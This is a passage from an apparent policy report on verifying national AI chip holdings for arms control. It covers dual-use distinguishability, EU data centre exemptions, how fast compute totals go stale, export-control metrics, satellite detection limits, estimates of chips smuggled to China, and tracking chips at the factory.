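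The figure of 90,000 probably exaggerates what the armed forces could use at short notice, because they would need suitable models, secure connections and people with clearance to run the work. Under the US Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines commit particular aircraft to the military in advance, and in August 2021 the Pentagon called up 18 of them to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan. If cloud companies made similar commitments, a state could count only the committed chips. But that count would leave out any others the government might seize in a war.

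### Silos and fermenters

The military share of a shared cloud is hard to count for reasons that have affected arms control before. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that "dual use", the usual term for technology with both civilian and military applications, is too broad because it fits almost every weapon. They separate it into two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether developers make them and users deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to look more closely, and they are more likely to uncover secrets unrelated to the agreement if integration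 is also high.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, which make 29 cases because some changed category over time. The last column of the table counts the cases in which they found any agreement, including a few that the winners of a war imposed on the losers.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Example | Cases with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Long-range rockets since 1970 | 2 of 2 |
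| High | High | Armoured vehicles | 16 of 16 |
| Low | Low | Nuclear technology | 3 of 6 |
| Low | High | Biotechnology since 1953 | 1 of 5 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row a "dead zone". The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. States reached some agreement in all 18 cases where they could tell military from civilian use, but in only 4 of the 11 where they could not. This suggests that being able to tell the two apart helps states agree, but the cases are few and politics affected all of them. Counting agreements also gives a weak treaty the same weight as a strict one.

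A technology can move between these categories. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze long-range missiles, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch centres. American analysts could now tell them apart from a distance, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

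Satellites became harder to classify as military or civilian. The early ones had narrow and fairly obvious jobs, but by the 1980s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, but the Americans insisted it was a civilian vehicle. Three rounds of talks on these weapons failed.

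A large AI data centre, like a missile silo, is a fixed installation that is hard to hide, since it needs a great deal of power and cooling. But its use is at least as ambiguous as that of biotechnology, which Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, compares to a fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Military and civilian work can use identical chips, and a cloud provider can switch a chip from one to the other in minutes without changing anything a satellite could see.

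Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Their argument is mainly about AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in their code. They studied complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not components such as microprocessors. They think most of what they left out would count as indistinguishable and highly integrated, but add that states have had little reason to limit such things.

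Whether AI chips belong in the dead zone depends on what a treaty requires states to declare. If states must declare the military share of a shared cloud, inspectors have to distinguish military work from civilian work, and chips seem to belong there. If states must declare all AI chips above a certain speed, whoever uses them, inspectors don't need to make that distinction. The remaining problem is that a visit might reveal other secrets, which Vaynman and Volpe also consider the problem with inspecting armoured vehicles. The CFE negotiators dealt with it by limiting when and where inspectors could go.

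A state could also make its military computing easier to tell apart from civilian computing by keeping it in closed cloud regions, much as the superpowers' use of silos distinguished their missiles from space rockets. It would lose the convenience of ordinary cloud capacity, and a rival would still have to trust that no military work ran elsewhere.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest another option, regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Other states could then object to an attack without having counted the chips behind it, but only after the damage was done.

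### What a total gives away

Even a state that could calculate its military share might refuse to declare it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large AI training runs. Each would get some warning of what the other was doing, but the reports would also reveal things the agreement did not cover.

A series of aggregate reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine the reports with satellite images, electricity use, hiring and shipments of parts to estimate how quickly the state could mobilise its compute in a crisis. Daley adds that a rival can store today's reports and study them later with better AI, so a government cannot know in advance how much it is disclosing.

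In the invented cloud, the military's 5,000 chips give about 3.7 million chip-hours in an average month. If the armed forces suddenly used all 15,000 chips in their contract, the next monthly report of the military total would show about 11 million. The rival would learn that something was happening, and over several crises it would learn how fast the ministry could increase its use. An annual figure would hide most of this, but it would arrive too late to serve as a warning.

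In reply, Daley proposes "filterability", a requirement that the monitoring system separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else, and that the inspected state be able to check what the system has collected, kept and passed on. Cryptography could help. For instance, a data centre could prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the details of the run. Researchers have tested ways to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley concedes that nobody has shown that filterability would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Some information would still leak, because intelligence agencies have other sources.

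Filterability is more useful for a limit than for a total. If a treaty capped military use at 20,000 chips, the invented state could in principle prove that it was under the cap without revealing whether it used 5,000 chips or 15,000. Filtering would not help if the treaty required the state to publish the number, because that is what the ministry wants to keep secret. Daley is writing about training runs, not holdings, and a yearly count of all the chips in a country would reveal less than frequent reports on how they are used. But the count would still show a rival roughly how much computing the state could mobilise.

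Even with better technology, governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismology could not determine the right number, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Governments discussing AI could get stuck in the same way over how large an undeclared military share to tolerate.

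### The European Union's exemption for defence

The European Union has already had to distinguish military from civilian data centres, though for a different purpose. Since 2024, larger data centres have had to report their energy and water use every year under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets the threshold at a power demand of 500 kilowatts for computing equipment. At 900 H100e per megawatt, that is about 450 H100e.

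The directive exempts data centres "used for" or "providing their services exclusively with the final aim ..." defence and civil protection. The word "exclusively" appears only in the second phrase, so it may not apply to the first. Read literally, the exemption might cover a commercial site with one military customer, because the armed forces use it for defence.

The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), a trade body, interprets the exemption more narrowly. According to its guide *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024), a site is exempt only if defence and civil protection are its exclusive function, so mixed sites would have to report. This reading is more plausible, since the other would let a commercial data centre avoid the rules by renting a few servers to an army, but it has no legal force.

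The operator of a mixed site reports figures for the whole site, such as power demand, energy use, floor area and server capacity, and no item on the form separates military from civilian work. If the invented cloud were in Europe, the ordinary chips doing military work, 3,000 on average, would be included in their buildings' totals but not identified as military. The 4,000 chips in the closed region would be exempt if the region were a data centre in its own right, because operators report each data centre separately, even on a shared campus. If the same chips were in a locked hall inside a larger commercial data centre, their electricity use would be included in that data centre's report. Whether they were exempt would therefore depend on how the company had divided up its buildings.

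Counting the exempt sites would not give a purely military total either. The exemption also covers civil protection, which includes responses to floods, fires and other emergencies, so the count would include data centres that serve only disaster agencies.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of XXX supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (draft, March 2026) would add the exemption to the reporting regulation itself. It keeps the ambiguous word order but specifies that the site must support the defence and civil protection "of a Member State", which need not be the one where the site is located. A French military data centre in Belgium would be exempt, but the operator of one that served only American forces in Germany might have to argue that the site also supported Germany's defence. Linklaters' legal summary *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*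 (2026) reports that a revised draft from July 2026 kept an exemption for defence and still needed approval.

Arms control negotiators would want to count the sites that the European directive leaves out. But if they borrowed its wording and counted only sites that served defence exclusively, a ministry could remove a site from the total by renting one rack to a university.

Nobody can work out the military share by subtraction from the European figures. The European Commission's online dashboard shows only totals for each country and for the whole Union. The data are also incomplete. Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres* reports that only about a third of operators had submitted complete data, so capacity missing from the database could belong to an army or to a company that had not reported it.

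## How quickly does a total go out of date?

Armies keep tanks for decades. The T-55, designed in the 1950s, still counted toward the CFE limits in the 1990s. If an army of constant size keeps each tank for 40 years, it replaces 2.5 percent of them a year. A year-old total would still be correct, and nearly all the tanks would be the same ones.

AI chips are replaced much faster than tanks. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 226,000 A100s, its main AI chip before the H100, in the second quarter of 2022, but only 15,000 in the last quarter of 2023, after customers had moved to the H100. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Nvidia's Blackwell generation had largely replaced the H100 and H200 by January 2026.

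Each generation also adds far more computing power than the one before. Nvidia sold roughly 700,000 A100s in 2022, equivalent to about 221,000 H100s. In the third quarter of 2023 alone, it sold about 260,000 H100s.

### Growth of 2.6 times a year

Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had begun to ship but did not appear in the company's reported sales for the quarter ending in July 2026.

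Those figures measure the amount sold in each quarter, while a national total measures the stock that exists at a given time. Li found that the world's stock of rated 8-bit compute grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated growth by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, so the stock's growth has probably slowed somewhat too.

When a stock grows to 2.6 times its size in a year, about 62 percent of it is less than a year old at the end of that year. For an army that keeps its tanks for 40 years, the share is 2.5 percent.

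### A report six months old

If growth is steady, a report of age *t* years shows this share of the true total:

share = 1 ÷ 2.6^*t*

If a state's computing power grows 2.6 times a year, a total declared six months ago covers 62 percent of what the state has now (1 ÷ 1.61), and a total declared a year ago covers 38 percent (1 ÷ 2.6). A state that declared the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips a year ago would now have the equivalent of 260,000.

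The Soviet withdrawals before the CFE Treaty are a demanding comparison because tank totals rarely change so fast. According to the Soviet Union's own figures, the number of its tanks west of the Urals fell by half in 28 months, or about 26 percent a year. The table shows how far off an old report would be in each case.

| Age of the report | AI compute, as a share of the true total | Soviet tanks, 1988–1990, as a share of the true total |
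|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 103% |
| 3 months | 79% | 108% |
| 6 months | 62% | 116% |
| 12 months | 38% | 135% |

Even during one of the largest withdrawals of the century, a year-old tank report was more accurate than a six-month-old report on AI chips would be now. How outdated a chip report is also depends on the unit. Agentic inference capacity grew to 4.6 times its earlier level in a year, so a year-old report would show only 22 percent of current capacity.

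Small holdings can change faster than these averages. The number of American tanks in Europe rose from 61 to 108 in a year, so the old figure was only 56 percent of the new one. A single new data centre can also make a small country's computing total out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre in the world had 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and that the record has doubled every seven months. If state B in the earlier example, whose companies owned 100,000 H100e, bought the chips for one site of 300,000, its ownership total would quadruple.

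An old comparison between two countries can still be useful if both stocks have grown at the same rate, because their ratio stays the same. But both figures must be for the same date. If two states with equal stocks reported six months apart, the later one would appear to have 1.6 times as much. The CFE states avoided this because they all reported their holdings as of 1 January.

Growth rates also differ between countries. China's official figures rose by 18 percent in the first three months of 2026, while growth of 2.6 times a year would mean 27 percent over the same period. Two agencies produced the Chinese figures, though, so the true rate could easily be higher or lower.

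### Chips in warehouses

At any time, some of the chips companies have bought are not yet running. In its estimate of OpenAI's compute, Epoch AI assumed that a chip starts running between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records the sale, with a middle value of about one quarter. Because the total sold grows 2.6 times a year, a delay of one quarter means that only 79 percent of the chips sold so far are running, and a delay of two quarters means that 62 percent are. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 16 million were running.

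Some chips wait longer because there is nowhere to install them. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", TechRadar reported. According to Techzine, Microsoft lacked suitable data centres with enough power and water. Epoch AI warns that some chips may never go into operation.

Other chips have been made but not sold. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that about 700,000 H200s were in inventory at the start of 2026, and it treats them as unsold. Their combined rated speed equals that of all the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count for China.

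A declaration would need a rule for these cases. The CFE Treaty let states leave out tanks still in the factory but made them count tanks stored in depots. The same rule seems sensible for chips. If only installed chips counted, a state could keep a reserve in a warehouse next to a half-empty data centre and declare none of it.

Chips also break or wear out, and companies retire old ones to free space and electricity for faster models. Epoch AI does not subtract these chips from its totals. It says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though exactly how many is disputed, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use.

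For now, this uncertainty has little effect on the total. If sales had always grown by a factor of 2.6 each year, chips more than three years old would make up about 6 percent of all the compute ever sold, and chips more than five years old less than 1 percent. Failures of newer chips could matter more. If 5 percent of working chips failed each year, about 5 percent of all the compute ever sold would be out of order, which is still much less than the share waiting for installation.

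The service life of chips would matter far more if growth stopped, for instance because a treaty limited new purchases. If a state bought 1 million identical chips every year, its stock would settle at 3 million if each chip lasted three years, and at 6 million if each lasted six. The totals under a treaty that stopped growth would therefore depend on service life, which is one of the least certain facts about AI hardware.

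### From MTOPS to TPP

A total can also go out of date because the definition behind it does. The CFE definition of a tank remained useful because civilian vehicles were unlikely to acquire a 75-millimetre gun. But when the United States tried to keep powerful computers from rival armed forces, it found that definitions of such machines became outdated.

In the 1990s, US export rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Exporters needed a licence to send a machine above a certain rating to countries such as China and Russia. The history that follows comes mainly from *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programmes for Congress. The later figures come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

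| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1996, a computer for a military buyer in these countries needed a licence if it performed at 2,000 MTOPS or more. By August 2000, according to GAO, the fastest mass-market processor performed at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so a good office computer would have counted as a high performance computer under the 1996 rule.

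The government therefore set new limits by asking what the industry expected to sell within six months. In 2000 it learned that an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS would probably be widely available early the next year, so it set the limit at 28,000. This kept the rule enforceable, but the limit no longer had much to do with how a foreign army could use a computer. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that ran on machines above 20,000. The president's report to Congress on the change discussed only 22 applications.

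The auditors' more basic objection was that the rules limited individual machines, but a buyer could link many permitted machines into a cluster. By 1999, engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit the government set the following year. Such a cluster needs about 20 of the fastest mass-market processors of the time, if their ratings are simply added. A research centre in India, which was subject to the same limit as China, had already built its own cluster.

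Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO auditors that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. But a government with skilled engineers could do this work, and GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective.

It also called MTOPS an outdated and invalid measure. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how fast it could fetch data from memory or exchange data with other processors. Experts at a 1997 meeting had found that real systems' performance differed from their ratings by a factor of two. H100e has much the same weakness today.

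A Commerce Department committee had studied three replacements, but none solved the problem of clusters. The auditors recommended that a panel of experts look for a better system. The Commerce and Defense departments replied that they were already reviewing the matter, but neither supplied evidence when the auditors asked for it. The next increase came a month later, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that it was also inadequately justified.

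The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* describes a high performance computer as either a single machine or a group of easily available workstations or personal computers. Including such clusters makes this a better description of computing power, but an export official who sees one personal computer leave the country still cannot tell whether it will join a cluster.

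In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, or APP. The formula adds up the speed of all the processors in a machine, after multiplying each by a weight:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × rated speed with numbers of 64 bits or more)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. APP, the new measure, suited scientific work such as weather forecasting and weapons simulation, which needs very precise numbers. It ignores the 8-bit and 16-bit numbers that AI mostly uses, so it did not suit AI.

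When the government began to restrict AI chips in October 2022, it therefore used the measure that it named TPP a year later. Converting a limit in MTOPS into APP or TPP requires knowing the machine's design, so the three measures do not form one series. A national total kept in the official measure would have had to start again each time the measure changed.

### A minimum speed

Clusters are less of a problem for a national total than for an export limit, because a total adds the machines together anyway. But a total still needs a minimum chip speed, or states would have to declare every laptop and phone. Chips just below the minimum are then not counted, however many a state has. For example, if states declared only chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, China could leave out all of its H20s, which together amount to 224,000 H100e.

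If the minimum stays the same for long enough, it also starts to cover things nobody meant to count. In 2023 Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, already exceeded a TPP of 4,800, one of the US limits for AI chips.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, two ordinary servers with eight H100s each would be exactly at the limit for unmonitored clusters. A single server with eight B200s is equivalent to about 20 H100s and would exceed the limit, so a company could break the rule by replacing two old servers with one new one.

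### Keeping a total current

Reporting more often would reduce the error. If a stock grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, a quarterly report would show 79 percent of the true total on the day before the next one, and a monthly report 92 percent. To keep the error below 2.5 percent, a state would have to report about every nine days. Under the CFE Treaty's rule on announcing changes of 10 percent, it would have to send a notice every 36 days.

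Frequent reports are harder to compare, because the timing of deliveries matters more. A large shipment that arrives on 2 April instead of 30 March can make one quarter look weak and the next look strong. Frequent reports would also give rivals more to analyse. Daley described the same danger for reports on training runs.

States could take a full inventory once a year and report only deliveries in between. Suppose a state has 100,000 H100e on 1 January and receives 27,000 in the first quarter and 34,000 in the second. Anyone could add these to estimate its July total at about 161,000. Outsiders can check the reported deliveries against chip makers' sales, which are the main evidence for Epoch AI's totals.

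The sum of deliveries becomes a less accurate measure of the real stock as chips fail, are retired or cross borders, so the yearly inventory would still be necessary. The reporting periods also have to match. Nvidia's financial quarters differ from calendar quarters, as do those of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. Epoch AI converts them by assuming that sales are constant within each period. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, moving a quarter by one month changes its figure by about 8 percent, enough to mislead anyone comparing two countries that use different calendars.

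Readers could later correct a list of chips by type and year of delivery, though it would be no more current than a single number. One line might read "A100, delivered in 2022: 50,000". If companies turned out to usually retire such chips after four years, an analyst could delete that line in 2026 and keep the rest. But analysts would have to choose a unit and a service life before they could compare such lists, and two who chose differently would get different totals from the same declarations. A committee would also have to add new products to the list every few months.

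Negotiators could also agree in advance on a rule for raising the minimum speed. This would keep games hardware out of the count without the repeated political decisions of the MTOPS years. The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar schedule for its ceilings on approved companies, which were to rise eightfold by 2027, roughly in line with the growth of the world's compute.

A moving minimum does more damage to comparability than a moving ceiling, because chips can drop out of the total while still installed. Suppose the minimum were always a tenth of the speed of the fastest chip on sale. When that was the H100, the minimum would have been 0.1 H100e, and an H20, at 0.15, would have counted. Once the B200 came on the market at 2.5 H100e, the minimum would have risen to 0.25. China's total would have fallen because it no longer included any H20s, even though Chinese companies were still buying them.

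When governments change the minimum, they could make totals easier to compare by publishing that year's total under both the old and the new one, much as statisticians link an old price index to a new one. But a low, fixed minimum combined with a list by type and year seems better for measuring holdings. States would have to keep counting some old chips, but as long as growth continues, those chips soon become such a small part of the total that a rough count is enough.

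## How completely can AI chips be found and counted?

Once states have agreed on a minimum speed for AI chips, the number in a country on 1 January is definite, even if nobody knows it. The military share of a shared cloud, by contrast, depends on what somebody decides "military" means. For chips, the only question is how much of the stock someone could find.

Outsiders know a good deal about how many AI chips the makers have sold, less about who bought them, and even less about where they are.

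### Sold, traced and located

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Of these, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them and located facilities that hold 15 percent. Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners nobody has identified.

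These figures are in H100-equivalents (H100e), the unit Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses to measure ownership. The figure for China, 1.12 million, could not be a count of chips, because Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s alone. It is close to the 1.16 million H100e that ChinaTalk's figures give for open purchases and Huawei chips.

The 15 percent figure also needs correcting because it is based on an older total. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered by then. The same 2.5 million would be only 12 percent of the later total of 20.2 million.

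Epoch AI has since located many more. Its *Methodology* for its data centre database estimates that the sites in the database held 46 percent of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

The database covers 96 sites, most of them in the United States, and its coverage of China is much poorer. Outsiders can study individual Chinese sites. For example, Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the site with the most computing power in the world. But the Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data to compare countries, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information is available.

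### Accounts, customs records, permits and satellite images

The sales figures come mainly from company accounts. Epoch AI takes the revenue that Nvidia or AMD reports from AI chips and divides it by an estimated average price. It says most of its ranges span a factor of about two. It is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips.

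Tracing chips to owners takes more guesswork. Nvidia has said that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that revenue between those customers and checks the split against their capital spending, according to its *Methodology* for the ownership data. It raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales from about 11 percent to about 13 percent, because the lower figure implied that Nvidia chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI boom.

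That adjustment is reasonable, but "traced" overstates what was done, because nobody followed those chips to Meta's buildings. This matters less for a national total by ownership, since the five largest buyers are all American and a mistake about Meta's share would mostly reassign chips from one American company to another.

Customs records show which borders the hardware crossed. Their main weakness is broad product categories: Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that the trade codes alone don't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Comparing two countries' records can still reveal possible smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3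 billion of smuggled chips, although differences in how the two countries record trade could explain part of it.

Epoch AI starts its search for AI data centres with news reports, company announcements and satellite images. A large AI data centre has cooling equipment outside, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. American companies usually need an air quality permit for the generators, and the application lists how many there are and how much power each supplies.

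Epoch AI then estimates the site's power from the cooling equipment, mostly by counting and measuring the fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Epoch AI expects its estimates of a site's computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

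Converting power into chips adds another error. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists the two largest sites by power:

| Site | Power for computing equipment | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's campus in Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e |

The Amazon site has more electricity than Colossus 2 but less computing power per megawatt. An analyst who knew only how much electricity Colossus 2 had, and assumed it used Amazon's mix of chips, would underestimate its computing power by about a third.

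### Sites below 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs heavy cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. Smaller sites can use the same kind of cooling as ordinary commercial buildings, and there are far more of them. They cite a 2023 estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

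The 10-megawatt limit rests on one analysis, by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four sites are very few for setting a limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centres. Some large sites may also be missed. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

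Satellites are much better suited to estimating a country's total than to enforcing a strict ban. China owned roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so missing a site of 10,000 would change the total by only about 0.5 percent. Missing a hundred sites of 5,000 each would leave out a quarter of the total. But under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a single site of 10,000 would be 625 times the limit for unmonitored chips, and such limits would probably have to fall as developers learn to do more with less compute.

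### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Smuggled chips are the largest known gap in the ownership data. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. It combined two separate estimates, one of the chips that left legal supply chains and one of the chips on sale in China.

The estimate of diverted chips starts with a list of alleged cases from indictments and press reports, which add up to almost 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that. In one, the US Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, though the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of it as reaching China. In the other, according to press reports, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia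 could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

Epoch AI gives an indictment more weight than a press report. Its simulation draws random values, as ChinaTalk's did for rented chips. In the simulation, between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro hardware reaches China. The range for Megaspeed starts at zero because chips missing from an inventory do not prove smuggling. Epoch AI also applies a general discount of about 20 percent to allow for inaccurate reports.

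Epoch AI's estimate also has to allow for undiscovered cases. If the known cases brought 150,000 H100e into China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. The total is 1.5 million if they detect 10 percent, and about 190,000 if they detect 80 percent. Epoch AI uses this whole range of detection rates, with a median of about 25 percent. The detection rate affects the result more than any other number, yet Epoch AI chose the median partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

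Epoch AI estimates the number of chips on sale by multiplying the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* found roughly 70 to 100 vendors in 2024, some offering dozens of chips and others thousands. Epoch AI assumes that a typical vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors.

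| Estimate | Median (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted from legal supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| On sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined range is narrower because Epoch AI averages random results from the two models, and extreme values in one rarely coincide with extremes in the other. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because the two models' evidence is not independent. Several cases appear in both models, and some of the servers that reporters saw on sale may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment.

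Agreement with other researchers is also weaker support than it looks, because the estimates are not independent. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk built its figure of 452,000 H100e on that work, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of the Chinese market from it. The choice of unit explains part of the remaining difference. Epoch AI's median is 47 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e but only about 23 percent higher in chips, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent, faster models.

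Records of particular chips cover only a tiny part of these totals. C4ADS (2026), a US research group that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese procurement records and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutions had bought over about six months. It also found 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million, in trade data from 2023 to 2025. C4ADS thinks this is almost certainly an undercount.

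New cases also keep appearing. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers with B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At eight chips per server, that is about 1,040 chips, or 2,600 H100e. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes a much larger US case. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, $300 million would buy about 17,000 H100e. Such cases can become public long after the chips have moved, so estimates for past years will probably keep changing.

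The range matters a great deal for China's total. Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned about 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2025, counting chips bought openly, Huawei chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers.

| Smuggled chips (H100e) | China's total | Smuggled share of that total | China's share of the world's 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.65 million | 18% | 8% |
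| 660,000 | 2.02 million | 33% | 10% |
| 1.6 million | 2.96 million | 54% | 15% |

The world total is the same in every row because Nvidia had already reported selling the chips, and smuggling changes only which country they are in. The median of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute but a third of China's, so a world total can be accurate even when a national one is not.

### Counting at the factory

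Advanced AI chips are easier to count than many weapons in one major respect, because very few companies make them. A rifle can come from any of hundreds of factories, and a workshop can build a cheap drone from parts bought online.

A modern AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data quickly. A factory makes the processor on a silicon wafer, and a packaging plant then mounts the processor next to the memory on a shared base, usually by a process called CoWoS. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced wafers and dominates this kind of packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025.

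The same four companies used only about 12 percent of the advanced wafers. Most of the rest went into other products, such as phones and laptops, so an inspector counting wafers would have to exclude a large majority of them. The packaging plant is a better place to count, because nearly everything there is an AI chip and is almost finished.

Counting chips at the factory gives a world total. National totals require tracking each chip after it leaves, which in practice means giving it an identity number and recording every transfer. Suppose a plant packages 100,000 chips, 500 fail testing, server makers receive the other 99,500, and data centres register 99,000. Inspectors would then know that 500 working chips went missing between the server makers and the data centres, and could start looking there. An estimate based on revenue could not show that those chips were missing.

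Koopmanschap and Barten propose a system of this kind. States would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored facility, normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. They expect this to be technically sufficient today. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether, because so few factories are involved. Some chips might still disappear in transit, but secretly building a factory for advanced chips is not currently feasible.

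That conclusion covers only the technology. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. These omissions are serious for a count of China's total compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so Huawei's output hardly affects the world total. But about half of the compute that ChinaTalk places inside China is Chinese-made, and counting it at the source would require access to Chinese factories.

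Baker and colleagues are more cautious about what states could do now. They distinguish checking how known data centres are used from looking for hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence can help with both tasks and need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with confidence, but only after substantial research on hardware-based methods.

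### Chips that have already left the factory

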